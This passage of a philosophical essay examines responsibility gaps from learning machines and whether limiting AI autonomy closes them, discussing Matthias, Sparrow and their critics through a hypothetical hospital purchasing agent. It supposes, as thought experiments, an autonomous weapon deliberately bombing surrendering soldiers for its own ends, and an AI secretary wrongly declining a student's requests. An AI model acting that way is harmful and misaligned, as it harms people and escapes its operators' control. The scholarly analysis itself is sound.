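# Does Restricting AI Autonomy Close Responsibility Gaps?

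## What is a responsibility gap, and what would it mean to close one?

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that keep learning during use, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Philosophers now discuss responsibility gaps in connection with self-driving cars, diagnostic software and AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by taking actions such as placing orders, sending messages and making payments.

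Some philosophers infer that people should not let such machines act on their own. This argument for limits needs four premises. First, learning machines must really cause harms for which no one is responsible. Second, those gaps must be bad enough to justify restricting the machines. Third, the restriction must put a responsible human back in place. Fourth, it must be true that no milder measure, such as a law that makes a machine's owner pay, would work as well. All four premises depend on what "responsible" means, and the word has several meanings.

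### Control and knowledge

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, illustrate three of the meanings of responsibility with a scientist who breaks a tube of poison in her laboratory and kills several colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she is causally responsible, because she is part of the chain of events, but not morally responsible. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, and others may rightly condemn or punish her. In both cases she has a role responsibility, the duty to keep the laboratory safe, which she has whether or not anything breaks. Responsibility gaps concern moral responsibility. People build and run the machines, so some people are always causally responsible, and Lauwaert and Oimann add that developers' duties only increase when nobody can predict what a machine will decide.

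Two conditions for responsibility separate the scientist who stumbles from the one who murders. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over the outcome. On a standard reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this means she must have been able to do otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, the facts that made the outcome likely. Both conditions go back to Aristotle. He held that people earn praise or blame only for what they themselves cause and do knowingly, as *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) notes. Most philosophers treat the two conditions as separate, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list several who treat knowledge as part of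 control.

Knowledge is the more complicated of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, it seems, John must be aware that he is starting a treadmill and not, say, switching on a light. He must also be aware that the act is wrong or has the features that make it wrong, that it may cause harm, and that he could do something else instead. Philosophers dispute the details of all these requirements, but most agree that ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault. If John threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, he may well still be to blame for Mary's broken arm. For consequences, the usual test is reasonable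 foreseeability, i.e. whether John should have seen the harm coming.

Philosophers disagree about how precisely John must have foreseen the harm to be blameworthy. Some hold that he must have believed Mary might break an arm, others that it is enough if he believed somebody might get hurt. The difference matters for machines because a developer can seldom name the particular mistake a learning system will make, but knows that it will make some. The developer therefore nearly always has an excuse on the first view, but much less often on the second. A few philosophers set an even stricter condition, arguing that ignorance is culpable only if it traces back to a moment when the person knowingly did wrong. That would make blame rare in ordinary life too.

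For engineers, Porter and colleagues translate the two conditions as control over *what* a system does and control over *how* it does it. Giving a car the ability to overtake belongs to the "what", and understanding how the car will use that ability belongs to the "how". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators rely on the same two conditions, because they assume that the people they regulate know the risks of their activity and can control them.

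### Blame, answers and payment

A person who meets both conditions for a wrongful harm, and has no excuse, is culpable, meaning he deserves blame and perhaps punishment. Answerability is a different kind of responsibility that obliges a person to explain and justify his part in a harm, whether or not he is to blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or bear a penalty, with or without fault.

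A person can be answerable for a harm without being culpable for it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams the case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Suppose that his brakes were sound, that he was driving slowly and that nobody could have foreseen that the child would dash into the road. He is not culpable, but Kiener holds that he is still answerable, because he caused a type of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. The child's parents may ask him what happened and what care he took, and he owes them a reply, even if it is only that he did his best and it was not enough. He would show the family disrespect if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

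David Shoemaker, whose theory of answerability Kiener opposes, concludes instead that the lorry driver has nothing to answer for. On Shoemaker's theory, people answer for what reflects their judgment, and the driver endorses no reason for hitting a child and has no bad habit to correct. This dispute matters because someone who carefully puts a well-tested machine to work is in much the same position as the driver.

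Whether the driver must pay is a separate question that depends on the law. If the law requires fault, he owes nothing. Under strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, he pays although he is blameless. The law might instead require payment from the lorry's owner, who was at home at the time. If the driver had been reading a message on his phone, but nobody could ever prove it, he would be culpable and still pay nothing under a fault rule.

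People are asked to answer for an outcome before they are blamed for it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose AI secretary keeps declining a student's requests for supervision. She first owes the student an answer. She may offer a justification, that the secretary ranked the requests correctly against more urgent work and nothing went wrong. Or she may offer an excuse, conceding that her instructions should have set supervision apart from routine mail but adding that she could not reasonably have known this. If she can offer neither, she is open to blame.

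### Four gaps

If there are several kinds of responsibility, there can be several kinds of responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) identify four, with different causes, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias and Sparrow had in mind. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate it with a road crash involving an automated driving system. A driver operates the car, a manufacturer sells it, a second company supplies its digital systems, a third supplies the machine learning, other drivers' trips provide the data, and public agencies set standards and license drivers. Somebody in this network may act wrongly and still have a legitimate excuse, because nobody could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. Learning software makes the problem worse because it behaves in ways its makers cannot foresee or inspect.

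A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. For example, a doctor might rely on a program for a diagnosis and be unable to tell the patient why the program gave it. This can happen because the software is opaque, but also because companies often keep how a system works secret from its users, even when engineers understand it.

The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who must explain their decisions to a public forum that can question and judge them. Case workers once decided on benefits and could give reasons. Automation has moved much of that discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms that voters cannot hold to account. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American welfare systems whose private contractors could not or would not say why the software had failed.

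These three gaps concern past events, while the *active responsibility gap* concerns the future. It is people's failure to see or act on their duty to prevent harm. For example, a technology manager may sincerely believe that the ill effects of her products are none of her business. Or soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

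In *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the field, Da Silva (2024) doubts that the four kinds of gap belong under one heading. Better explanations of software might help citizens question officials but still leave nobody to blame for a death. The doubt seems justified at least for active responsibility. A manager who neglects a duty to prevent harm may be to blame for that harm, so a gap in active responsibility can exist without a culpability gap.

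Moral accountability is similar to answerability, but one difference between them matters for machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count the doctor who cannot explain the diagnosis as an instance of the gap. Baum and colleagues would say that the patient still has a right to an answer, even if the doctor cannot reconstruct what the machine did. The doctor can still say why she relied on the program and what she did to check it.

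### Misfortunes and many hands

Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a case where there is less responsibility to assign, under the leading theories, than robust intuitions suggest there should be. A storm that destroys a house despite everyone's reasonable precautions does not create a gap. The owner may want someone to hold responsible, but nobody in the debate thinks that someone ought to be. Da Silva also discusses a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists when something that is at least a minimal agent does a thing, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been responsible. A storm doesn't meet this definition because it is not even a minimal agent. Some accidents with machines don't meet it either. If a self-driving lorry took the place of Williams's driver and the child ran out just as suddenly, there would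 be no culpability gap, because a human driver would also have been blameless.

There is also no responsibility gap when someone is responsible but can't be found. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it did wrong but is long gone, and the victim doesn't know who it was. In a true gap, we could know all the facts and still find no one responsible.

Large organisations produce this kind of ignorance because so many people contribute to a decision. Thompson (2017) writes in *Designing Responsibility* that "the profusion of agents obscures the location of agency", which is known as the problem of many hands. On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers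 had not fitted lights that might have alerted the captain. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that several people were morally responsible, but that it is hard to work out who was responsible for what, and to what extent.

Yet the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the same ferry disaster as an example of a gap. Da Silva reports that the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to penalise. Several people may each bear a little blame, and their combined blame may still fall short of what nearly 200 deaths seem to demand. So finding one engineer who was slightly careless does not prove that there is no gap.

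A responsibility gap can also arise in a small group with no machine involved. Da Silva describes a committee of three that will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority votes yes on each of three issues. Each member votes no on a different issue, and so opposes the cut. Every issue still passes two to one, so the cut goes through. The employees feel wronged, and each member can point to having voted no on one of the issues.

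Writers use the term "responsibility gap" in different ways. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) quotes a rival definition of the problem of many hands, on which it arises when a collective is responsible but none of its members is. That would make it a gap in individual responsibility. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gaps people attribute to AI are really problems of many hands or collective agency. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower concepts.

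### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" is as ambiguous as "responsibility". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci try to shift attention away from "autonomous systems", partly because philosophers disagree so much about what machine autonomy is. People use the word for at least three different properties.

Reed and colleagues call a system fully autonomous when it can make and carry out decisions without human approval. They contrast this with a system that only analyses and recommends, where a human, at least in theory, makes the final decision.

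A system may also choose for itself what to do. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy from solution autonomy. With today's agents, the user sets the goal and the agent works out how to achieve it, and may call on other software or agents to do so. Its actions can surprise the user even when the goal was clear.

A system may also change by learning, and Porter and colleagues explain why this worries safety engineers. An authority can test one conventional vehicle and trust that the thousandth will behave in the same way. Systems that learn in use are alike when they leave the factory, but they diverge as they encounter different data. When one of them does harm, it is hard to tell a design error from a learning error.

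A system can have any one of these three kinds of autonomy without the others. A thermostat acts without approval but doesn't choose or learn. A route planner chooses the means of reaching a destination, but a person does the driving. A diagnostic program can keep learning for years while only giving advice. A limit on autonomy, meaning a rule or design that bars a system from some actions or from acting without a human's approval, may therefore reduce one kind of autonomy and leave the others unchanged.

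### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital buys an AI purchasing agent from the software company that built and trained it. The company is the developer, and the hospital, which uses the agent for its own purposes, is the deployer. The hospital gives the agent the goal of keeping the pharmacy stocked within budget. The agent picks products and suppliers, and it learns from each delivery which suppliers are reliable.

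During a shortage, a hospital's usual supplier of an injectable drug runs out. The agent orders a replacement from a manufacturer that has delivered other drugs on time. The replacement has the same active ingredient but a different preservative, which can build up in patients whose kidneys work poorly. The leaflet in the box mentions this. The ward gives the replacement the same way it gave the old product, and after some days a patient with kidney disease suffers lasting injury.

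Nobody at the hospital or the company intended or foresaw the injury. A human buyer with pharmacy training would probably have compared the preservatives. The agent never chose this manufacturer in the company's tests, but learned to favour it from the hospital's own deliveries. Its log records the product, the price and the delivery date, but not the reason for the choice.

The case has three versions, in which the same product reaches the same patient.

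- **Version A.** The agent places the order alone. The pharmacy learns of it when the boxes arrive.
- **Version B.** The agent proposes each order, and a pharmacist approves or rejects it. She is the supervisor, the individual whom the hospital has assigned to the task. Her screen shows the product, the price and the delivery date. She approves this order, one of about ninety that day.
- **Version C.** The agent orders without approval but may choose only from a fixed list of substitutes. The hospital's pharmacists drew up the list before the agent went into service, and the replacement is on it.

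Version B requires the agent to get approval before it acts but leaves it free to choose and to learn. Version C lets it act without approval but limits it to a list of means, so learning can only change which of them it prefers.

### What "closing" a gap could mean

Closing a responsibility gap might mean finding someone to blame. Nobody can do this just by passing a law, because a person whom the law treats as responsible may not actually be responsible. In that case, as Da Silva observes, the gap remains. Apologies can raise the same difficulty, because it is unclear whether a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for conduct in which he had no part.

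Closing a gap might also mean finding someone who must answer for the harm. Baum and colleagues claim to do this for AI agents by making the person who directs an agent answer for its harms regardless of fault. They treat who must compensate the victim as a separate question. Closing a gap might instead mean finding someone to pay. A law that charges the deployer for every injury gets money to the victim, but the deployer can pay without explaining anything or having done anything wrong. Conversely, an engineer who turns out to have falsified a safety test is plainly to blame but may be unable to pay for a lifetime of care. A measure that supplies a culprit, an answer or a payment may therefore leave the victim without the other two.

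## How do Matthias and Sparrow argue that no one is responsible?

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argues that no one is responsible for some of the harm learning machines do, because no one has enough control over them. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a sufficiently autonomous weapon makes its own decisions, and that nobody else can fairly be blamed for them. Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons, whereas Matthias thinks people cannot do without learning machines and must change their moral and legal practice instead.

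### Control and the operating manual

Matthias holds that a person is responsible for something only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. On his account, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine has this control at first and passes it to the operator through the operating manual. Because the manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use, the operator can predict its behaviour and decide how to use it. She accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the machine then does something that the manual does not describe, she no longer has control, and the manufacturer is responsible.

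Common knowledge can take the place of a printed manual. Everybody knows how a candle works, so a man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

Sometimes no one is responsible for a loss because no one had control. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible. Matthias does not find this troubling. Societies treat such losses as accidents and share the cost through taxes or insurance.

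He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns. Each time it crosses some ground, it stores a picture of the ground and an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it meets ground that looks similar, it uses the stored estimate to decide whether to go around. The vehicle again falls into a hole, but this time the operator gave no command that caused the loss. The programmer can reply that similar-looking ground usually is similar, and that he wrote the software correctly. The decision depended on experience gathered on Mars, which was not in the program when the vehicle left Earth.

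Another of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The manufacturer may also be able to prove mathematically that the lift will eventually come close to the shortest possible average wait, but nobody can use that proof to predict what the lift will do to a particular passenger on a particular morning.

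In both examples, the manufacturer can no longer pass control of the machine to the operator, because he cannot describe in advance what it will do. The manufacturer has lost control too, so neither of them has it. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for this growing class of machine actions, over which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility. Blaming the manufacturer or the operator for these actions would be unjust.

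Two of Matthias's other examples involve more serious harms than a lost vehicle or a missed meeting, for which people don't urgently want a culprit. A robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. A diagnostic program wrongly identifies lung cancer in healthy people because its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would almost never miss a tumour.

### How programmers lost control

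Matthias supports these examples with an account of how programming changed. A traditional programmer writes every instruction. She can inspect the program at any moment, explain how it works and correct any line. If it goes wrong, the error is hers, and others can rightly hold her responsible.

A programmer gives up a little control when she builds an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored facts and rules. A car mechanic might use one to trace a fault in an engine. The programmer writes the rules, but she may not know the order in which the software searches them. Matthias does not think this matters much, since she can still read and correct each rule.

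A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a large number of numerical weights. What it has learned is spread across all of them, not written as rules that someone could read. Its maker can feed it test cases and watch the output, but she cannot look up what it has learned or what it has failed to learn. Matthias considers the second even more important.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, also makes testing less useful. Matthias has in mind systems that keep learning while they work. Suppose the office tower holds a week-long conference on the 34th floor. The lifts should learn to wait there when idle, and to stop waiting there when the conference ends. They can discover this only by trying things out, and some of what they try will be wrong. The maker has to permit some errors after delivery, because a system that never risked a mistake could not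 adapt. Test results also go out of date, since the system changes after the test.

Genetic programming gives the designer even less control than a neural network does. The designer of a neural network still decides on its structure, inputs and outputs. In genetic programming, no human writes the final program. A computer generates many candidate programs, discards the ones that do badly and recombines the rest over many generations.

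Matthias ends with autonomous agents, which act where their programmer cannot see them. If something goes wrong, she may not find out until it is too late to intervene. By this stage, he writes, the programmer has turned from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". Much of her control has passed to the agent's surroundings, including the people and situations it learns from.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to present-day AI agents. Such an agent's actions can depend on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the agent has generated, the software tools it calls and the other agents it meets. No one involved has complete control over the result. This suggests that Matthias's argument does not depend on learning during use, because an agent that stopped learning before its release could still be unpredictable in the way he describes.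 But complete control is a very high standard, which even the driver of an ordinary car on an icy road does not meet. Matthias requires only enough control, and he does not say how much that is.

Matthias also takes a side, with little argument, in the dispute about how precisely a person must foresee a harm. A manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses such figures as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because they do not guarantee that a given lift will make no mistake. But if foreseeing that some passenger will be stranded is enough, the figure looks very useful, since the manufacturer knew the risk and sold the lift anyway. Another footnote concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Matthias calls this "a different point", though it may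 well matter most to a victim.

### Why Matthias does not call for limits

According to Matthias, a society can either stop using learning machines or face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He says that giving up the machines is "not a realistic option". Traffic control, planetary exploration and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can fully check, and he thinks most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. He also rejects human checking of every decision as impracticable, since people often use these machines where no expert is available or where events move too fast for one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* restates his position as a choice between banning the machine and facing the gap, which can make him sound as if he favours a ban.

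Matthias concludes that societies must address the gap "in moral practice and legislation", but he does not say in the 2004 paper what the new practice or law should be. His 2008 book, *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* ("Automata as Bearers of Rights"), is described in its subtitle as a plea for a change in the law. The title suggests that he wanted to give machines legal rights.

In an interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), Matthias said that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution and was widening into a "responsibility abyss". He saw no benefit in it. But he also said that "AI is not our main problem", because large companies and rich people already escape responsibility for much of what they do. As a remedy, he called for social justice and for holding them accountable.

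### A weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

Sparrow does not cite Matthias or use the term "responsibility gap". He starts from an imagined war crime. An uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him at once. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when there is no pilot.

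Sparrow stipulates that neither a targeting error nor confusion in the orders explains the attack. He also supposes that the weapon understood the situation and had reasons for the killing, though none that justified it. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, wanted to frighten the soldiers who were watching, or sought revenge for other robots that the enemy had destroyed.

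The weapon in Sparrow's example is autonomous in a demanding sense. It has internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and it revises them in light of experience. Its behaviour is hard to predict but not random, because it acts for reasons. People often also call a weapon autonomous when it merely steers itself to a target after launch, but Sparrow thinks these weapons raise no new moral questions.

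Sparrow combines this picture with the principle that nobody else is responsible for an agent's autonomous actions, because they come from the agent itself and serve its own ends. In a note, he admits that this is too simple, since people can share responsibility for what another agent does if they helped it or created the circumstances in which it acted. This admission matters because sending an armed machine into battle looks very much like creating those circumstances.

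### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility, starting with the people who designed and programmed the weapon. They are to blame if they were negligent, but he gives two reasons why they might not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, in which case those who sent it into battle anyway took on the responsibility. More importantly, a weapon that learns can come to make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

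The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since she knows that the weapon may go wrong when she orders its use. Armies already apply this reasoning to artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who ordered the firing is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow grants that the comparison might hold if "autonomous" only meant "unpredictable". But he thinks it must mean more, because otherwise weapons would become less reliable as they became more autonomous, whereas supporters of smart weapons expect them to be *more* reliable than artillery. He argues that the new weapons differ from artillery because they choose their own targets. The officer's orders influence that choice but do not determine it, so if the weapon really chooses, it is no longer fair to hold her responsible for the deaths.

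Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, explain the point by comparing the weapon to a human subordinate. A commander is responsible for what happens when a soldier follows her orders, but not for what he does when he disobeys them. The comparison helps only if a machine can disobey as a soldier can, which Sparrow does not claim to have shown. He says the sense in which the weapon "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious", because explaining it would require a theory of free will. His case against blaming the commander is therefore weaker than his case against blaming the programmer, who is absent when the weapon goes into action and may have given a clear warning.

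The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that someone can be morally responsible only if it makes sense to punish or reward them. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered and its suffering mattered to us as a person's does. A grieving family would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears were short of oil or that it could no longer play chess online. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it later proved innocent.

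A machine that could suffer in the right way would be a moral person, and its destruction would be as bad as the death of a soldier. Armies want robots so that they can fight without losing soldiers, and using such a machine would defeat that purpose. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever be able to suffer in this way and is sure that none will in the foreseeable future.

Simpson and Müller call Sparrow's argument a trilemma because it offers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each. Robillard (2025) sets it out in numbered steps in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, and one step is that there are no other plausible candidates. Sparrow needs this step but does not defend it. For example, he does not consider the officials who bought the weapon or the ministers who approved its use.

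### Child soldiers

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how a machine could be autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility and yet not be responsible itself. Children make decisions and act on them, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But children do not understand the full moral meaning of what they do, and it would be wrong to punish them as war criminals. When a child army kills civilians, Sparrow writes, the civilians die "without anyone being responsible for their deaths".

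He stresses that the problem is independence, not unreliability. Sending a child to assassinate someone may be a surer way to kill that person than dropping a bomb from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person but might not, because the child can act independently.

Sparrow therefore describes a range of cases. Tools are at one end. They only play a causal part in what happens, and if anyone is responsible for the result, it is the user. Full moral agents, who are responsible for themselves, are at the other end. The beings in between are too independent for whoever set them in motion to be responsible for what they do, but have too little moral understanding to be responsible themselves. This middle zone has vague borders at both ends. Sparrow thinks people try to ignore it in practice by treating everything as either a tool or a full agent, but the case of children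 shows that this does not always work. He expects sophisticated robot weapons to enter the zone and stay there for the foreseeable future. Champagne (2025) describes the resulting machines as able to decide as human adults do but not to feel as they do, so the bad consequences of their decisions cannot hurt them.

Sparrow uses the example of child soldiers to explain how such a zone could exist. The example does not show that the adults in command are not responsible, and many people would blame them first. In a note, Sparrow says that the lack of a responsible killer is far from the main thing wrong with using children in war.

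### Why a just war needs someone responsible

Sparrow needs a further premise to conclude that armies may not use the weapon, and he takes it from just war theory, the body of thought about when and how people may fight. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.

Sparrow's main reason for insisting that someone be responsible for deaths in war is respect. If nobody need accept responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that the rules of war make no sense unless someone is responsible. For example, the rule that soldiers must tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones assumes that somebody is responsible for each attack. He also argues that without responsible people,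 there would be no one to prosecute for war crimes, and armies would behave much worse.

The condition applies to kinds of weapon. A single death for which nobody is responsible does not make a war unjust, because accidents happen. Sparrow objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason, since nobody decides who will step on one.

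These reasons call for different kinds of responsibility. Prosecutors need a culpable person, while the relatives are owed something closer to answerability. A commander might be able to tell them why she deployed the weapon and what precautions she took, even if she did not deserve punishment. Sparrow treats the two kinds of responsibility as one requirement, so he does not ask whether an answerable but blameless commander would satisfy part of it.

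Sparrow considers simply declaring the commander responsible. That would give the enemy someone to hold to account, but the army would risk punishing an officer for something she could not control. He concludes that deploying autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame, and is therefore unethical.

Sparrow's conclusion does not cover the weapons that existed when he wrote in 2007, which he says remain comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. One of these, Boeing's SLAM-ER cruise missile, could already choose a target once it reached its area of operations. Official use of the word "autonomous" has since become much broader than his. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select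 and attack targets without further human intervention. That definition seems to fit the SLAM-ER too. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose a system called Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims guns at them. Nothing in JURIST's description suggests that Bullfrog has ends of its own, so Sparrow's argument probably does not apply to it.

Sparrow later made this restriction clearer in *Robots and Respect*, where he acknowledges that his argument about responsibility probably depends on an idea of autonomy that is "richer and more demanding" than the article's working definition. He thinks that at least some weapons then in early development would have no agency and would merely carry out their commander's intentions. He still supports a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, but for another reason. Many people feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows deep disrespect for that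 person's humanity, and he argues that such shared attitudes partly determine what respect requires. This argument for a ban would hold even if a commander were fully responsible for every death.

### Two different gaps

Simpson and Müller point out that Sparrow's gap is narrower than Matthias's. Matthias sees a gap whenever a machine adapts to its surroundings and so becomes partly unpredictable. Sparrow also requires that the machine act for reasons of its own, though not well enough to count as a full moral agent.

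Only one of these gaps applies to the hospital's purchasing agent. In Version A, where the agent orders alone, the software company can reply, as the lift manufacturer did, that the machine learned its behaviour after delivery. The hospital can say that it couldn't have known from the documentation which supplier the agent would pick. By Matthias's reasoning, neither had enough control to be responsible for the patient's injury.

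By Sparrow's reasoning, the hospital is probably responsible. The agent pursues a goal that the hospital gave it and has nothing like values or ends of its own. It is unpredictable, as artillery is, but Sparrow allows that someone who knowingly uses an unpredictable tool may be responsible for the result. His argument therefore gives little support to worries about responsibility gaps in hospitals, banks or offices. For most machines now in use, the claim that no one is responsible depends on something like Matthias's argument.

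### The argument for limits

Worry about responsibility has led campaigners and governments to demand restrictions. In 2015, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic recommended that states prohibit fully autonomous weapons "in order to preempt the accountability gap" (Common Dreams, 2015). Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala and other countries raised the same concern at UN talks ten years later (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Some proposals stop short of a ban. According to JURIST, an April 2026 summary by the chair of a UN expert group would let states use autonomous weapons inside a defined area, provided that people can switch them off in time and the weapons cannot significantly change their own mission. The reasoning has also spread beyond war. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes, defends and tests software, cites Matthias in a discussion of bounded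 autonomy.

The simplest version of the argument has two premises, which Lauwaert attributes to Sparrow: autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, and an act is admissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. If both are true, nobody may use the weapons. But these premises don't justify a limit that leaves the machine in use. A ban removes the gap along with the machine, whereas a limited machine may still cause harm, and a human must then be responsible for it. The argument for limits therefore needs four premises: the gap is real, it is bad enough to count against using the machines as they are, a limit would restore a responsible human, and no measure with smaller drawbacks than a limit would do as well.

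Matthias and Sparrow both claim that no human is responsible for certain harms. Matthias makes this claim about learning machines already in use or under development in 2004, while Sparrow makes it about future weapons, provided they become autonomous in his demanding sense.

Matthias and Sparrow disagree about how much the gap counts against using the machines. Matthias calls it a threat to the consistency of society's moral framework and to the foundation of liability in law. But the argument for limits requires the gap to be bad enough to outweigh what people lose by restricting the machines, and Matthias denies that it is, at least if restricting them means giving them up. Sparrow doesn't weigh the gap against these losses, because he treats responsibility for deaths as a condition that any just war must meet. That reason is specific to killing in war, so someone who wants to restrict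 a hospital's purchasing agent needs a different one.

Neither Matthias nor Sparrow defends the claim that a limit would restore a responsible human. Sparrow's conclusion doesn't need it, because he can assume that if an army leaves the weapon in its hangar and sends soldiers, the soldiers and their officers are responsible for what they do. He accepts that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects military pressure to end that practice. Matthias allows that an expert who verified every diagnosis could assume responsibility for it, but thinks this would make the machine pointless.

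Matthias rejects the last premise, that no less drastic measure would do as well, or at least hopes it is false. His call for new moral practice and legislation makes sense only if a society can deal with the gap while keeping its machines. Sparrow comes closer to accepting the premise, but he examines only one alternative, making the commanding officer responsible by decree, and rejects it as unfair to the officer. He does not discuss whether a state could take responsibility for its weapons or compensate the families of the dead.

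## Are the critics right that there is no gap?

The argument for limiting AI autonomy depends on the claim that learning machines sometimes cause harms for which no one is responsible. Several philosophers deny this. Kiener points out that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it, so a critic can argue either that somebody is responsible for the harm or that nobody needs to be.

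### A commander's control over risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that the commander of an autonomous weapon has enough control to be responsible for what it does. In his example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone wrongly classifies some surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets and bombs them. Sparrow's weapon, by contrast, commits a deliberate crime.

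Himmelreich accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if she gives the order and does not occur if she doesn't. An "order" includes any description of a mission that a machine can process.

Suppose the drone attacks the wrong people on one mission in two hundred. The commander does not control whether it bombs these particular soldiers, because on most similar missions the same order would not lead to such a bombing. But she does control whether people in the region face that risk, because that depends on whether she sends the drone. Himmelreich concludes that control over the risk is enough to ground her responsibility in part. He limits this conclusion to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon.

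Armies already think this way about human subordinates. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation under which "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do", although no commander decides where each soldier aims.

A defender of Sparrow could accept all this and reply that the commander is responsible for imposing a risk. If the mission was necessary and the risk was low, she was right to impose it, and then she does not seem to be to blame for the deaths. Himmelreich's argument is compatible with this reply. He says responsibility need not involve blame and may consist in having to explain one's actions and perhaps apologise. He also discusses only the control condition, not the knowledge condition. So he gives a good reason to think the commander is answerable, but not that she is to blame.

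### Products that may sometimes fail

Simpson and Müller attack Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers, but they agree that a child's independence can mean no one is fully responsible for a death. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller think that if the boys' parents could not have foreseen this, no one was fully morally responsible for his death.

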